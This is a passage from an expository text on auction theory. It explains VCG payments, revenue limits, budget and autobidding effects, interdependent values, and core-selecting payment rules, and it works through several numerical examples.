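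The envelope argument needs a smooth path of possible value functions between any two that the bidder might have. Holmström calls a set with this property smoothly connected. Convex sets, in which any blend of two possible value functions is also possible, are smoothly connected. For example, a seller may know that an extra item never lowers the value of a bundle, but this knowledge does not allow any new payment rules, because blending two such value functions gives another one. A path may also consist of several smooth pieces, so the theorem covers bidders who each want one particular bundle, unknown to the seller, as long as the bundle could be worth any amount from zero up. The path can lower the value of one bundle to zero and then raise the value of another.

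Holmström considered this a negative result because Groves payments generally do not add up to zero, which is a problem for a group that wants neither a surplus nor a subsidy. Narrowing the range of possible values does not usually help.

### No efficient auction raises more

The envelope formula also limits the seller's average revenue. *Efficient Mechanism Design* (Krishna and Perry, 1998) proves that if bidders' values are independent and each bidder's set of possible values is convex and includes zero, no efficient, truthful and voluntary auction raises more on average than VCG. Truthful here means that honesty is each bidder's best choice on average when the others are honest. This requirement is weaker than dominance, so the theorem also covers auctions in which honesty is not a dominant strategy.

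If another efficient and truthful auction collected more from a bidder on average than VCG does, then by the envelope formula the bidder's expected payoff would be lower than under VCG by a fixed amount, whatever its values. A bidder who values everything at zero has a payoff of zero under VCG, so it would expect to lose money in the other auction and would not participate.

The theorem compares VCG only with other efficient auctions. A seller who is willing to leave an item unsold can sometimes earn more. With two bidders whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a minimum price of 50 raises the average revenue of a second-price auction from about 33 to about 42, although the item then goes unsold a quarter of the time.

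Krishna and Perry also use the theorem to show that some goals are impossible. Suppose a seller values an item at 4, a buyer values it at 10, and each knows only its own value. To make truthful reporting optimal for both, VCG charges the buyer 4 and pays the seller 10, so somebody else has to supply the other 6. Since no efficient, truthful and voluntary scheme collects more than VCG on average, none can arrange such trades without a subsidy when the ranges of possible values overlap. Vickrey's marketing agency had the same problem, since it paid out more than it took in.

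### When the seller can rule out some values

Zero matters in these results because a bidder who values everything at zero has the least reason to take part. A seller who knows that a bidder's values are above zero can charge more. *Bicriteria Multidimensional Mechanism Design with Side Information*, by Balcan, Prasad and Sandholm (2023), builds on Krishna and Perry's work to define a "weakest-type" version of VCG, where a bidder's type is its value function. The seller replaces V(N without i) with the lowest possible value of V(N), given the others' bids and what the seller knows about bidder i.

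Suppose the seller in the four-bidder auction knows that AB is worth at least 12 to bidder 1. With a bid of 12, the best total would be 12 + 6 = 18, so bidder 1 pays 18 − 6 = 12 instead of 11, and its discount falls from 3 to 2. If the seller knew only that AB was worth at least 9, the payment would still be 11, because a bid of 9 would not have won. If the seller knew the value was exactly 14, bidder 1 would pay 14 and get no discount. Balcan and colleagues therefore describe the discount as an "information rent," which a bidder earns from information the seller lacks.

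Bidder 1 still cannot influence the amount that replaces V(N without i), so truthful bidding remains optimal. Balcan and colleagues prove that participation is also voluntary and that, when the set of possible values is convex, no other efficient, truthful and voluntary auction raises more revenue. These guarantees depend on the seller being right about the possible values. If AB were worth only 9 to bidder 1 but the seller set the charge assuming it was worth at least 12, bidder 1 would lose the auction and still owe 18 − 17 = 1. Much of their paper therefore deals with predictions that may be wrong.

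If there is a gap in the possible values, payment rules outside the Groves family can also make truthful bidding optimal. Krishna and Perry give an example with one item. The first bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 3, while the second bidder's is either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. In a second-price auction, a second bidder with a value of 2 wins two-thirds of the time and pays 1 on average when it wins, so its expected gain is 2/3. If it reported a value of 1, it would win a third of the time at an average price of 1/2, for an expected gain of 1/2. The seller can therefore charge the difference, 1/6, as an entry fee whenever the second bidder reports a value of 2 or more. Truthful bidding is then still optimal on average, though it is no longer a dominant strategy. If values between 1 and 2 were possible, the fee would make some bidders lie, because those with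 values just above any cutoff would report a value just below it.

*Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces* (Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm, 2025) derives the revenue-maximizing payments when there are gaps in the set of possible valuations. In one example, bidder 1 bids 5 for A, bidder 2 bids 3 for B and bidder 3 bids 1 for A. The seller knows that bidder 1 wants either A or B but not both, and values the one it wants at 4 or more.

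- Ordinary VCG charges bidder 1 a price of 1. Without it, the others' best total is 4, and bidder 2's accepted bid is 3.
- The weakest-type rule charges 2. The lowest possible total is 5, which would arise if bidder 1 wanted B and bid 4 for it while bidder 3 took A.
- The best rule charges 4 for whichever item bidder 1 wins.

Bidder 1 has no reason to lie when the price is 4, because the item it wants is always worth at least that much and the other item is useless to it. In general, Prasad and colleagues find the highest payments consistent with truthful bidding and voluntary participation by solving a shortest-path problem. They leave open how to calculate the distances in that problem efficiently.

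Gaps in the possible values may be common in practice. Prasad and colleagues point out that the FCC has tried interfaces in which bidders click on fixed amounts instead of typing their own. Gaps give the seller extra options, but they do not affect the proof that honesty is a dominant strategy under ordinary VCG payments, because the proof places no restrictions on the possible values.

### Why a sure loser may not bother to bid

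Truthful bidding is weakly dominant, meaning that it never does worse than another strategy but often does no better. Bidder 1 gets the same payoff from any bid above 11, and bidders 3 and 4, who lose, would have done just as well by not bidding. Every untruthful strategy does worse than truthful bidding against some set of rival bids, but a bidder who can rule those bids out gains nothing by being truthful.

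Rothkopf shows how much this can cost the seller. In one example, two bidders compete for one item in a second-price auction. The weaker bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and the stronger bidder's anywhere from 5 to 10. Half the time, the weaker bidder's value is below 5, so that bidder is certain to lose to an honest rival. Its payoff is then zero whether it bids honestly, bids zero or doesn't bid.

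The seller, however, needs that losing bid to set the price. When the weaker bidder's value is below 5, its truthful bids average 2.5, and if it doesn't bid, the price is zero. Its value is below 5 half the time, so not bidding in those cases lowers the seller's expected revenue by 1.25, from 4.583 to 3.333. The stronger bidder's expected profit rises by the same amount, from 2.917 to 4.167.

Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither bidder can gain by changing its strategy alone. If submitting a bid costs anything, the weaker bidder strictly prefers not to bid when it is sure to lose. The example depends on that certainty, because a bidder with even a small chance of winning would have some reason to bid its true value, though perhaps not enough to justify the cost of preparing a bid.

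Some equilibria even give the item to the bidder who values it less. Suppose one bidder values an item at 10 and another values it at 8. If the second bids 20 and the first bids zero, the second wins and pays nothing. Neither can gain by changing its bid alone, since the first would have to pay 20 to win. This equilibrium seems less likely than one in which a sure loser doesn't bid, because the first bidder could bid 10 at no risk and would win if the second had bid any less than that.

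When bidders want bundles, the seller's revenue may depend entirely on losing bids. If bidders 3 and 4 in the four-bidder auction both realized they would lose and stayed away, bidders 1 and 2 would win the same items and pay nothing.

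## When bidders do not fit the assumptions

The proof that honest bidding is optimal assumes that a bidder knows what each bundle is worth to it, can bid that amount, and cares only about the value of what it wins minus what it pays. Many real bidders fail at least one of these conditions because they learn from their rivals what an item is worth, run short of money, or follow targets set by their managers.

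### Budget limits

Rothkopf once advised a bidder who valued a spectrum licence at $85 million but could finance only $65 million. In a second-price auction for one licence, such a bidder still has a dominant strategy, which is to bid $65 million. But the licence may go to a company that values it at only $70 million, and the seller can't tell whether a $65 million bid reflects the bidder's value or its budget.

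With several items, a budget can leave a bidder with no dominant strategy. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, two licences are for sale and each bidder can spend at most $1.2 billion. Bidder A values one licence at $1 billion and both at $2 billion. Bidder B wants one licence and values it at $0.8 billion. Bidder C also wants one and values it at either $1.1 billion or nothing, depending on whether it can get a substitute elsewhere. B and C bid honestly, but A does not know which value C has.

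If A could bid its true values, it would win both licences when C bids nothing and one licence when C bids $1.1 billion. It would pay $0.8 billion in either case, which it can afford. But if A cannot bid more than its budget of $1.2 billion for the pair, the outcome depends on its bid for a single licence, which we can call $x billion.

- **C bids nothing.** The auctioneer compares A's 1.2 for the pair with x + 0.8 for one licence each to A and B. If x is below 0.4, A wins both licences, pays 0.8 and gains 1.2. If x is higher, A wins one licence, pays nothing and gains 1.
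- **C bids 1.1.** B and C together offer 1.9, so A wins a licence alongside C only if x + 1.1 is more than 1.9. If x is above 0.8, A pays 0.8 and gains 0.2. If x is lower, A wins nothing.

No bid is both below 0.4 and above 0.8, so A's best bid depends on what C bids. The proof fails at step 4, where the auctioneer maximizes the total on the bidder's behalf, because A cannot report its true value for the pair. The auctioneer therefore maximizes the wrong total.

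Allowing A to bid more than its budget would solve the problem in this example, but A could then win at a price it cannot pay. If B and C each bid $0.9 billion, for instance, A's honest bids would win both licences for $1.8 billion. A different payment rule would not fully solve the problem either. According to *Overbidding and Inefficiencies in Multi-unit Vickrey Auctions for Normal Goods* (Baisa, 2015), Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan proved in 2012 that when budgets are private, no auction with dominant strategies always reaches a Pareto efficient outcome without paying bidders. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

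### Rising costs of money and attitudes to risk

A strict budget is an extreme case. More often, a bidder can borrow to spend more, but at rising interest rates. Baisa studies auctions of identical units in which bidders want at least as many units when they are richer. He shows that under Vickrey's rule, these bidders should report their demand for the first unit truthfully. They should never understate their demand for later units, and they often gain by overstating it.

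Each unit a bidder wins costs at least as much as the one before. A bidder that pays 2 for one unit and 8 for the next is in the same position as one that pays 8 for each and gets a refund of 6. The refund leaves the bidder with more money, so it is willing to pay more for the second unit.

Suppose two units are for sale and each is worth 11 to a bidder with 10 in cash. The bidder must borrow anything it spends beyond 10, and each borrowed dollar costs it 2. If both units had the same price, it would want the second only at a price of 7 or less. At 7, two units cost it 18 (10 in cash plus 4 borrowed dollars at 2 each) and one unit costs 7, so the second unit adds 11 to its costs, which is what the unit is worth to it. Its truthful bid for the second unit is therefore 7.

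If a rival bids 8 for one unit and 2 for another, this truthful bid wins only one unit, at a price of 2, for a gain of 9. A bid of 9 for the second unit would win both for 2 + 8 = 10, for a gain of 12. But if the rival bids 8 for each unit, the bid of 9 wins both for 16, which costs the bidder 22 with borrowing and leaves no gain. The truthful bid would win one unit for 8, for a gain of 3. The bidder therefore has no dominant strategy. Step 1 of the proof fails because it assumes that the payoff is value minus payment, which is not true when some dollars cost more than others.

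Baisa's result also covers some risk-averse bidders, such as investors who buy shares and accept more risk as they grow richer. The refund raises their demand for shares in the same way. A risk-averse bidder that wants only one unit should still bid the most it is willing to pay.

When bidders overstate their demand, fewer of them win, and each winner gets more units. Baisa compares Vickrey's rule with a uniform-price auction, in which all winners pay the highest losing bid for each unit. Bidders in the uniform-price auction tend to understate their demand for later units. Either auction can be more efficient. In one of his examples, the uniform-price outcome is always Pareto efficient and the Vickrey outcome sometimes is not, even though only one bidder lacks quasi-linear utility.

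### Automated bidders with spending or return targets

Many online advertisers set a budget or a target return and let software, called an autobidder, bid in each auction. Researchers usually assume that the autobidder maximizes the total value of the advertisements it wins, as long as that value is at least some multiple of what it pays. Step 1 fails here too, because payments matter only when they could make the autobidder miss its target.

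Suppose an autobidder is set to maximize total value while keeping total payment no higher than that value. It wins one advertisement worth 10 at a price of 4, which leaves 6 to spare. It can win another worth 3 if it pays 8. An honest bid of 3 would lose, but a bid of 9 would win, raising total value to 13 and total payment to 12. This meets the target, but the advertiser's profit falls from 6 to 1. As *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) explains, honest bids under VCG always maximize value minus payment but usually do not maximize value under a return target.

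*Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies auctions in which a shop can win several slots on the same results page for different products. Each autobidder bids its shop's values multiplied by a single number, which is at least 1. Dütting and colleagues prove that under VCG there is always an equilibrium in which each autobidder either meets its target exactly or uses the maximum multiplier allowed.

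They also prove that the total value in any such equilibrium is at least half the best possible total. The main step is to show that the value achieved plus the payments is at least the best possible total. Because every autobidder meets its target, payments cannot exceed the value achieved, so that value must be at least half the best possible total.

The loss can be nearly that large, as a version of their example shows. There are ten equally good slots. The first shop has one product whose advertisement is worth 10 and nine whose advertisements are worth 0.01 each. The second shop has ten products, each worth 1. The best allocation gives one slot to the first shop's main product and nine to the second shop, for a total of 19.

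Suppose the first shop's multiplier is at its maximum of 110. It bids 1,100 for its main product and 1.10 for each of the others, and wins all ten slots against the second shop's honest bids of 1. It pays 10, the sum of those bids, and gets a value of 10.09, so it meets its target. The second shop could win nine slots by bidding more than 1.10, but it would pay 9.90 for advertisements worth 9. The total value is therefore 10.09 out of a possible 19.

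*Robust Auction Design in the Auto-bidding World* (2021) attributes such losses to large differences in bidders' bid-to-value ratios, which let low-value bidders outbid high-value ones. It studies reserve prices (minimum prices for winning) as a partial remedy. Under VCG, a reserve price changes the bids of an autobidder with a return target but not those of a profit maximizer.

An advertiser may also gain by misleading its own autobidder. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) gives an example with two advertisers and four searches, each sold in a second-price auction. The first advertiser has a budget of 20 and the second a budget of 49. The table shows what each search is worth to each advertiser.

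| | Search 1 | Search 2 | Search 3 | Search 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First advertiser | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Second advertiser | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

If both report their true budgets, there is an equilibrium in which the autobidders multiply these values by 0.7 and 0.91. The first advertiser wins searches 1 and 2, which are worth 42.1 to it, and pays 19.11. If the first advertiser instead reports a budget of 10, it can no longer afford those prices, and this equilibrium disappears. In the equilibrium that remains, the first advertiser's autobidder bids its full values. The second advertiser pays 20 for search 4 and cannot afford another 30 for search 3, so its autobidder cuts its multiplier to about 0.22. The first advertiser then wins searches 1, 2 and 3, worth 72.1, for exactly 10.

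Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond the second-price rule to every auction that is truthful for profit maximizers, treats bidders symmetrically, and gives the same allocation when all bids are multiplied by the same number. They also find that advertisers have less to gain by misreporting when competition is intense for every search.

### When rivals have relevant information

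Companies bidding for an oil field may each have tested the ground, and each would revise its estimate if it saw the others' results. Economists call these interdependent values. A bidder with interdependent values has no fixed v_i to report, and its best bid depends on whether the others honestly reveal what they know through their bids. Chung and Ely (2019) note in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* that in general no efficient auction gives these bidders a dominant strategy.

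The second-price auction can also choose the wrong winner. Dasgupta and Maskin (2000), in *Efficient Auctions*, give an example with three buyers, who receive private signals s_1, s_2 and s_3. Their values for the item are:

- Buyer 1: s_1 + ½s_2 + ¼s_3
- Buyer 2: s_2 + ¼s_1 + ½s_3
- Buyer 3: s_3

If s_1 and s_2 are both 1, the item should go to buyer 1 when s_3 is slightly below 1 and to buyer 2 when s_3 is slightly above 1. Only buyer 3 knows s_3, so buyers 1 and 2 cannot take it into account in their sealed bids.

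Dasgupta and Maskin solve this by letting each buyer's bid depend on the other buyers' values. Suppose there are two buyers, and each one's value is its own signal plus half the other's. If the signals are 10 and 6, the values are 13 and 11. Buyer 1 does not know buyer 2's signal, but it can work out that its own value is 7.5 plus half of buyer 2's value, and submit that formula as its bid. Buyer 2 bids 4.5 plus half of buyer 1's value. The auctioneer solves the two equations, finds values of 13 and 11, and gives the item to buyer 1.

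Buyer 1 pays the lowest fixed amount that could have won against buyer 2's formula. That amount is 9, because 4.5 plus half of 9 is 9. In *A Generalized Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel (2000) applies the same principle to identical units, but his bidders report their signals instead of formulas. Each unit's price is based on the lowest signal the bidder could have reported and still won it. In the example, that signal is 6, which would make the item worth 6 + 3 = 9 to buyer 1. Dasgupta and Maskin prefer formulas because an auctioneer who collects signals must know how to convert them into values.

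If buyer 2 bids honestly, buyer 1 can do no better than to bid honestly too, whatever buyer 2's signal is. Honesty is therefore an ex post equilibrium, meaning that nobody would want to change their bid even after learning all the signals. This guarantee is weaker than dominance because it relies on the other bidders being honest. Suppose buyer 2's signal is 6 but it bids as though the signal were 9, which makes its formula 6.75 plus half of buyer 1's value. Buyer 1's honest bid then wins an item worth 13 at a price of 13.5. Chung and Ely add that there are usually many other ex post equilibria, most of them inefficient.

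The result also requires that when two bidders are tied for the highest value, each one's signal affects its own value more than it affects the other's. Dasgupta and Maskin show why with an example of two oil drillers. Oil sells for 4 per unit. The first driller has a fixed cost of 1 and a cost of 2 per unit, and the second has a fixed cost of 2 and a cost of 1 per unit. Only the first knows the quantity of oil, s, so the rights are worth 2s − 1 to the first driller and 3s − 2 to the second. It is efficient for the first driller to get the rights if s is between ½ and 1, and for the second to get them if s is greater than 1.

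If s is 2, the first driller gives up rights worth 3 by reporting it truthfully, so the seller would have to pay it at least 3 more than for a report of 0.8. No payment rule can make truthful reporting worthwhile in both cases, because a driller who had found 0.8 would then claim to have found 2 and collect the extra 3, which is more than the 0.6 that the rights are worth to it.

Each bidder's information must also reduce to a single number. Suppose two drillers have each tested half of a field, and each has a private drilling cost. A driller who has found 10 units of oil and has a cost of 4 will bid the same as one who has found 12 and has a cost of 6, since both expect the same profit. No auction can distinguish the two, but if the rival's cost is 5, efficiency requires the rights to go to the driller with a cost of 4 and not to the one with a cost of 6.

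Dasgupta and Maskin extend their auction to bundles by assuming that one number can summarize what a bidder knows about all of them. This assumption is demanding, but it can hold for companies bidding on power plants if their only private information is about the future price of electricity.

### The cost of finding out one's value

Working out what a bundle is worth may require engineers, lawyers or geological tests, and a bidder may have many bundles to value. The proof that honest bidding is optimal assumes this work is already done. Bidders have no dominant strategy for deciding how much of it to do. Rothkopf cites a 2001 result by Larson and Sandholm, who found no reasonable equilibrium in dominant strategies when bidders can improve their estimates by spending more effort.

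Suppose an item is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10 to a bidder, who can find out which for a cost of 2. Without investigating, it should bid the average of 5. Whether it should investigate depends on the highest rival bid:

| Rival's bid | Expected gain without investigating | Expected gain from investigating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0 | −1.5 |

The bidder therefore has a reason to study its rivals, which Vickrey's rule was supposed to make unnecessary. An ascending auction helps because the bidder can wait and see how high the price goes. In this example, it need not investigate until the price reaches 4. Even then, it has to guess whether the rival will drop out before the price reaches 6, because otherwise the investigation won't pay for itself.

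### Revealing values to later negotiating partners

A winner's honest bid can weaken its position in later negotiations, as it did for Rothkopf's contractor. Ausubel's *An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects* gives the example of a spectrum licence that the highest bidder values at $1 billion and the next-highest at $100 million. If the bids become public, equipment suppliers will know that the winner values the licence at $900 million more than it paid.

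Suppose the suppliers can capture a tenth of the gap between the winner's bid and its payment. An honest bid then costs the winner $90 million after the auction, while a bid of $500 million would cost it $40 million. The lower bid saves $50 million but loses the licence if a rival bids more than $500 million. Step 1 of the proof leaves out this cost, which depends on the winner's own bid. Rothkopf reports that he and two colleagues analyzed this problem in 1990 and found that bidders adjust their bids so that, on average, the auctioneer bears the whole cost.

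An ascending auction would reveal only that the winner's value was above $100 million. Ausubel's design protects winners similarly when the items are identical, because they do not reveal how much more than the final price they would have paid. For sealed bids, Ausubel and Milgrom point out that encryption can let people verify the result without seeing the bids. But in 2007, Rothkopf knew of no auction that had used encryption this way, and of no practical method for bundles in general. He warned that bidders may stop cooperating once they learn they have lost, so the auctioneer would need either deposits or a method that requires nothing further from losers. Ausubel and Milgrom doubt that secrecy is always essential, since many people tell eBay and Google the most they would pay.

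### Sequences of auctions

The proof assumes that losing is worth nothing, but a bidder who loses today may be able to buy tomorrow. In Juda's example, Alice can buy sand worth $1,000 to her in Bob's auction on either Monday or Tuesday. Suppose she thinks Tuesday's price is equally likely to be $600 or $900. If she loses on Monday, she can expect to gain ½ × $400 + ½ × $100 = $250 on Tuesday. She should therefore bid $1,000 − $250 = $750 on Monday, so her best bid depends on her forecast of Tuesday's price.

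Bob could sell both tons in one auction, but he cannot include sand that other people will sell later in the week. Juda and Parkes suggested using options. Alice would win an option on Monday instead of the sand itself, so she could still buy on Tuesday if the price were lower. But Bob would have to keep Monday's ton until she decided, and he might be left with it.

A budget can also link auctions that are otherwise separate, as when users bid for faster service from a language model over many batches. Harris and colleagues designed an autobidder that multiplies each request's value by a number that it adjusts according to the user's spending. The user's total shortfall against the best bidding policy in hindsight grows no faster than the square root of the number of auctions, so the average shortfall per auction shrinks towards zero.

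That guarantee concerns a single user's results and does not make the allocation efficient. For example, a user who values priority at 8 but has a multiplier of ½ bids 4 and is served after a user who values it at 5 and bids 5. Harris and colleagues show that total value falls only when different multipliers change the order of service in this way, and that the loss is limited by how much the multipliers vary.

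## Low revenue and payment rules that raise it

Vickrey discounts can add up to everything the winners bid, which leaves the seller with nothing. Ausubel and Milgrom give an example with two spectrum licences. Bidder 1 wants only the pair and bids $2 billion for it. Bidders 2 and 3 want one licence each, and each bids $2 billion. Bidders 2 and 3 win, so the best total, V(N), is $4 billion. If either winner were absent, the best total would be $2 billion. Each winner's discount is therefore $2 billion, the same as its bid, so both pay zero.

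If the seller in this example had sold the two licences as a single lot, all three bidders would have been willing to pay $2 billion, so the low payments are not due to a lack of competition. They are low because each one is the smallest bid that would have won if the other winner's bid had stayed the same. When bidder 3 bids $2 billion, bidder 2 needs to add almost nothing to match bidder 1, and when bidder 2 bids $2 billion, the same is true of bidder 3. But if both bid almost nothing, they would lose to bidder 1.

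*Bidder Feedback in First-Price Auctions for Video Advertising* (2025) describes the same effect in a commercial break, where one advertisement competes against a pair of others. If the publisher based its bidding advice on VCG payments, it would tell each advertiser in the pair that it could bid zero. If both bid zero, they would lose their places.

### When more bidders bring in less money

Without bidder 3 in the licence auction, bidders 1 and 2 would have tied at $2 billion, and the winner would have paid that amount. Bidder 3's participation therefore reduces the seller's revenue by $2 billion.

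A higher bid can also reduce revenue. In the auction of A, B and C, where bidders 1 to 4 bid 14 for AB, 6 for C, 5 for A and 12 for BC, bidders 1 and 2 win and pay a total of 14. If bidder 2 had bid 4, the same bidders would have won, but bidder 1 would have paid 17 − 4 = 13 and the seller would have collected 16. Raising bidder 2's bid from 4 to 6 lowers bidder 1's payment by 2 and leaves bidder 2's payment unchanged.

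Day and Milgrom (2007) point out in *Core-Selecting Package Auctions* that this gives a seller a reason to disqualify bidders after seeing the bids. Sellers can often do so, because they commonly check bidders' qualifications after the bidding ends. Bidders can also exploit the effect by colluding or bidding under several names.

Vickrey payments can even discourage useful mergers. Suppose bidders 2 and 3 could raise the value of the two licences from $4 billion to $4 billion plus X by combining their operations. If they merged, they would have to pay the $2 billion that bidder 1 offers for the pair, whereas they pay nothing as separate companies. According to Ausubel and Milgrom, the two bidders would therefore merge before the auction only if X were more than $2 billion, although any positive X would make the merger worthwhile for the economy.

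Zero revenue has occurred in practice, as in the FCC's sale near DeKalb and Kenosha. Maniyar cites work by Ausubel and Baranov that found three areas with zero revenue in the incentive auction. Sellers also have to defend low prices in public. Day and Milgrom recall that "heads rolled" in New Zealand after second-price spectrum auctions in which the highest bid was sometimes orders of magnitude above the second-highest.

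### The core as a minimum standard

Economists usually judge whether revenue is too low by asking whether the outcome is in the core. The seller's payoff is the cash it collects. An outcome is in the core if the payoffs add up to V(N) and, for every set S of bidders,

(seller's cash) + (payoffs of the bidders in S) ≥ V(S),

where V(S) is the highest total of compatible bids from S alone. If the inequality fails for some S, the seller and those bidders could make a deal that leaves all of them better off. Economists say that such a group blocks the outcome. Bidders cannot block anything without the seller, who has all the items.

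The VCG outcome in the auction of A, B and C fails this test, because bidders 3 and 4 together offer 17 and the seller collects only 14. If the seller sold A to bidder 3 for 4 and BC to bidder 4 for 11, it would collect 15, and bidders 3 and 4 would each gain 1. The two-licence auction also fails, because the seller and bidder 1 would both gain if bidder 1 bought the pair for $1 billion.

Ausubel and Milgrom defend the core as a competitive standard by imagining brokers who compete to hire the seller and groups of bidders. In equilibrium, no broker can profit by hiring a different group, which is also what the core requires. Day and Milgrom give a more practical reason. When an outcome is outside the core, the seller has turned down a group that offered more than the winners are paying, which a government would find hard to explain.

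A core outcome can raise little revenue. In the FCC sale, according to Maniyar, payments of about $237,000 would have been enough to rule out a side deal with Dish Network, although the winners had bid $12.2 million.

### Why the Vickrey discount is a bidder's best core payoff

No core outcome gives a bidder more than its Vickrey discount. If bidder 1 gained more than its discount of 3 in the auction of A, B and C, the seller and the other bidders would share less than 17 of the total value of 20. They can produce 17 without bidder 1, so they would do better to exclude it. In general, if bidder i gains more than V(N) − V(N without i), the others are left with less than V(N without i), which they can produce without i.

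Any one bidder can receive its full discount in some core outcome. For bidder 1, the seller can charge 11 for AB and charge bidder 2 its full bid of 6 for C. Bidder 1 then gains 3, the seller collects 17 and everyone else gains nothing. A group without bidder 1 can produce at most 17, which the seller already has. A group that includes both the seller and bidder 1 already has all 20. Similarly, bidder 2 can gain its discount of 3 if bidder 1 pays 14.

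VCG payments give each winner the highest payoff it could get in any core outcome, for a total of 6. But every core outcome gives the seller at least 17 of the total value of 20, which leaves at most 3 for the two winners together. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that when the VCG outcome is outside the core, the seller always collects less than it would in any core outcome. When the VCG outcome is in the core, it is the best core outcome for every bidder and the worst for the seller.

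### Substitutes and complements

Items are substitutes for a bidder if raising the price of one never lowers the bidder's demand for another. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that if the items are substitutes for every bidder, the VCG outcome is in the core. Adding a bidder then never reduces the seller's revenue.

When bidders see the items as substitutes, each bidder's marginal contribution to the total value shrinks as others join. A new bidder who takes some of the items leaves fewer for the rest. This affects them like a rise in the prices of the items taken, so they want the remaining items more. Giving a bundle to bidder i therefore reduces the other bidders' total value by more when there are more of them. Bidder i's own value for the bundle stays the same, so its contribution falls.

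Now imagine removing the winners one at a time. The first to go reduces the total by its discount. The second reduces it by at least its own discount, because it contributes more now that fewer bidders are left, and so on. Removing all the winners therefore costs at least the sum of their discounts:

V(N) − V(losers only) ≥ sum of the discounts.

Rearranging shows that the seller's revenue, V(N) minus the discounts, is at least what the losing bidders could offer. The same argument applies to any other group.

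The auction of A, B and C raises little revenue because one bidder's presence makes another more valuable. Bidder 2 adds 3 to the total value when bidder 1 is present but nothing otherwise, since bidders 3 and 4 can produce 17 by themselves. The discounts for bidders 1 and 2 add up to 6, but removing both lowers the total by only 3, from 20 to 17.

A small change to the two-licence example makes the items substitutes. Suppose bidder 1 bids $1 billion for each licence separately and $2 billion for both. Without bidder 2, bidder 1 would win one licence and the winning bids would total $3 billion. Bidder 2's discount and payment are therefore $1 billion each. Bidder 3 pays the same, so the seller collects $2 billion, which equals bidder 1's bid for both licences.

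Conversely, if the items are not substitutes for one bidder, and the other bidders could have any additive values (a bundle is worth the sum of its items), then for some of those values the VCG outcome is outside the core. For example, let bidder 1 value A and B together at 10 and either one alone at 0. Bidder 2 values each item at 5, and bidder 3 values only A, at 7. Bidder 3 wins A and bidder 2 wins B, for a total value of 12. If either winner is removed, the best total is 10, so each winner pays 2 less than its bid. Bidder 3 pays 5 and bidder 2 pays 3. The seller collects 8, although bidder 1 offered 10 for both items.

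Bidders who want bundles do not always cause this problem. Maniyar cites Bikhchandani and Ostroy's 2002 result that the VCG outcome is in the core exactly when removing any group of bidders would reduce total value by at least the sum of their discounts. The auction of A, B and C would have met this condition if bidder 3 had bid 8 for A, since neither winner would then have had a discount. But a seller who only knows that bidders may want bundles cannot be sure the condition will hold. Ausubel and Milgrom observe that VCG is therefore least dependable when items are complements, which is when bundle bidding should be most useful. Complements also cause trouble in ordinary markets. Milgrom proved in 2000 that, under similar conditions, only substitutes guarantee that item prices exist at which demand matches supply.

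### Payments that stay in the core

A core-selecting rule picks the same winners as VCG but raises their payments until no group can block the outcome. Ausubel and Milgrom's *Ascending Proxy Auctions* describes an early version, the ascending proxy auction. Bidders report their values to electronic agents, which bid for them in rounds. An agent whose bidder isn't currently winning makes its next most profitable bid, and the auction stops when no agent makes a new bid. The outcome is in the core for the reported values. If the items are substitutes and no bidder has a binding budget, it matches the VCG outcome.

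The auctioneer has to solve a winner determination problem in every round, and there may be a great many rounds. Day and Raghavan (2005), in *Fair Payments for Efficient Allocations in Public Sector Combinatorial Auctions*, found a more direct method:

1. Find the winners and their VCG payments, and start from those payments.
2. Look for the group that would offer the seller the most. To do this, lower each winner's bids by its current profit and solve the winner determination problem again.
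3. If the new total is no higher than the current payments, stop. Otherwise, add the constraint that the winners outside the group must together pay enough to match its offer.
4. Find the lowest total payment that meets all the constraints so far, with no winner paying less than its VCG payment or more than its bid. Return to step 2.

In step 2, the auctioneer lowers the winners' bids because a winner would join a rival group only if it kept at least its current profit. If the auctioneer used the full bids, it would overstate what the group could offer and charge the winners too much.

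In the auction of A, B and C, each winner starts with a profit of 3. The auctioneer lowers bidder 1's bid from 14 to 11 and bidder 2's from 6 to 3. Bidders 3 and 4 now have the highest total, 17, compared with 14 for bidders 1 and 2. This adds the constraint that bidders 1 and 2 must together pay at least 17.

Many pairs of payments add up to 17, from 11 and 6 to 14 and 3. A common choice is the pair nearest to the VCG payments, measured by the sum of squared differences. This choice splits the missing 3 equally, so bidder 1 pays 12.5 and bidder 2 pays 4.5. When the auctioneer repeats step 2, no group can offer more than 17, so the process ends. In the two-licence example, the same method charges each winner $1 billion.

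Day and Cramton (2012) report in *Quadratic Core-Selecting Payment Rules for Combinatorial Auctions* that European spectrum auctions have used this squared-distance calculation. According to *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules*, it is the core-selecting rule auctioneers use most. That paper tested 366 rules in 31 settings and found some that did better than it on efficiency, incentives and revenue.

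### What the core costs in honesty

No core-selecting rule can make honest bidding optimal in every case, because a rule that did so would have to charge VCG payments, which are sometimes outside the core.

Suppose bidder 2 lowers its bid for C from 6 to 4. It still wins, and the VCG payments become 13 and 3. They total 16, which is 1 less than the 17 that the core requires. Each winner therefore pays 0.5 more than its VCG payment, and bidder 2's payment falls from 4.5 to 3.5.

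| Payment rule | Bidder 2 bids 6 | Total | Bidder 2 bids 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-as-bid | 14 and 6 | 20 | 14 and 4 | 18 |
| VCG | 11 and 3 | 14 | 13 and 3 | 16 |
| Core, nearest to VCG | 12.5 and 4.5 | 17 | 13.5 and 3.5 | 17 |

Bidder 1 pays 1 more, which accounts for the entire saving. Bidder 1 could also shade, bidding 12 instead of 14, which would lower its payment from 12.5 to 11.5. But if both shade, they lose, so bidders again face some of the guesswork of pay-as-bid auctions.

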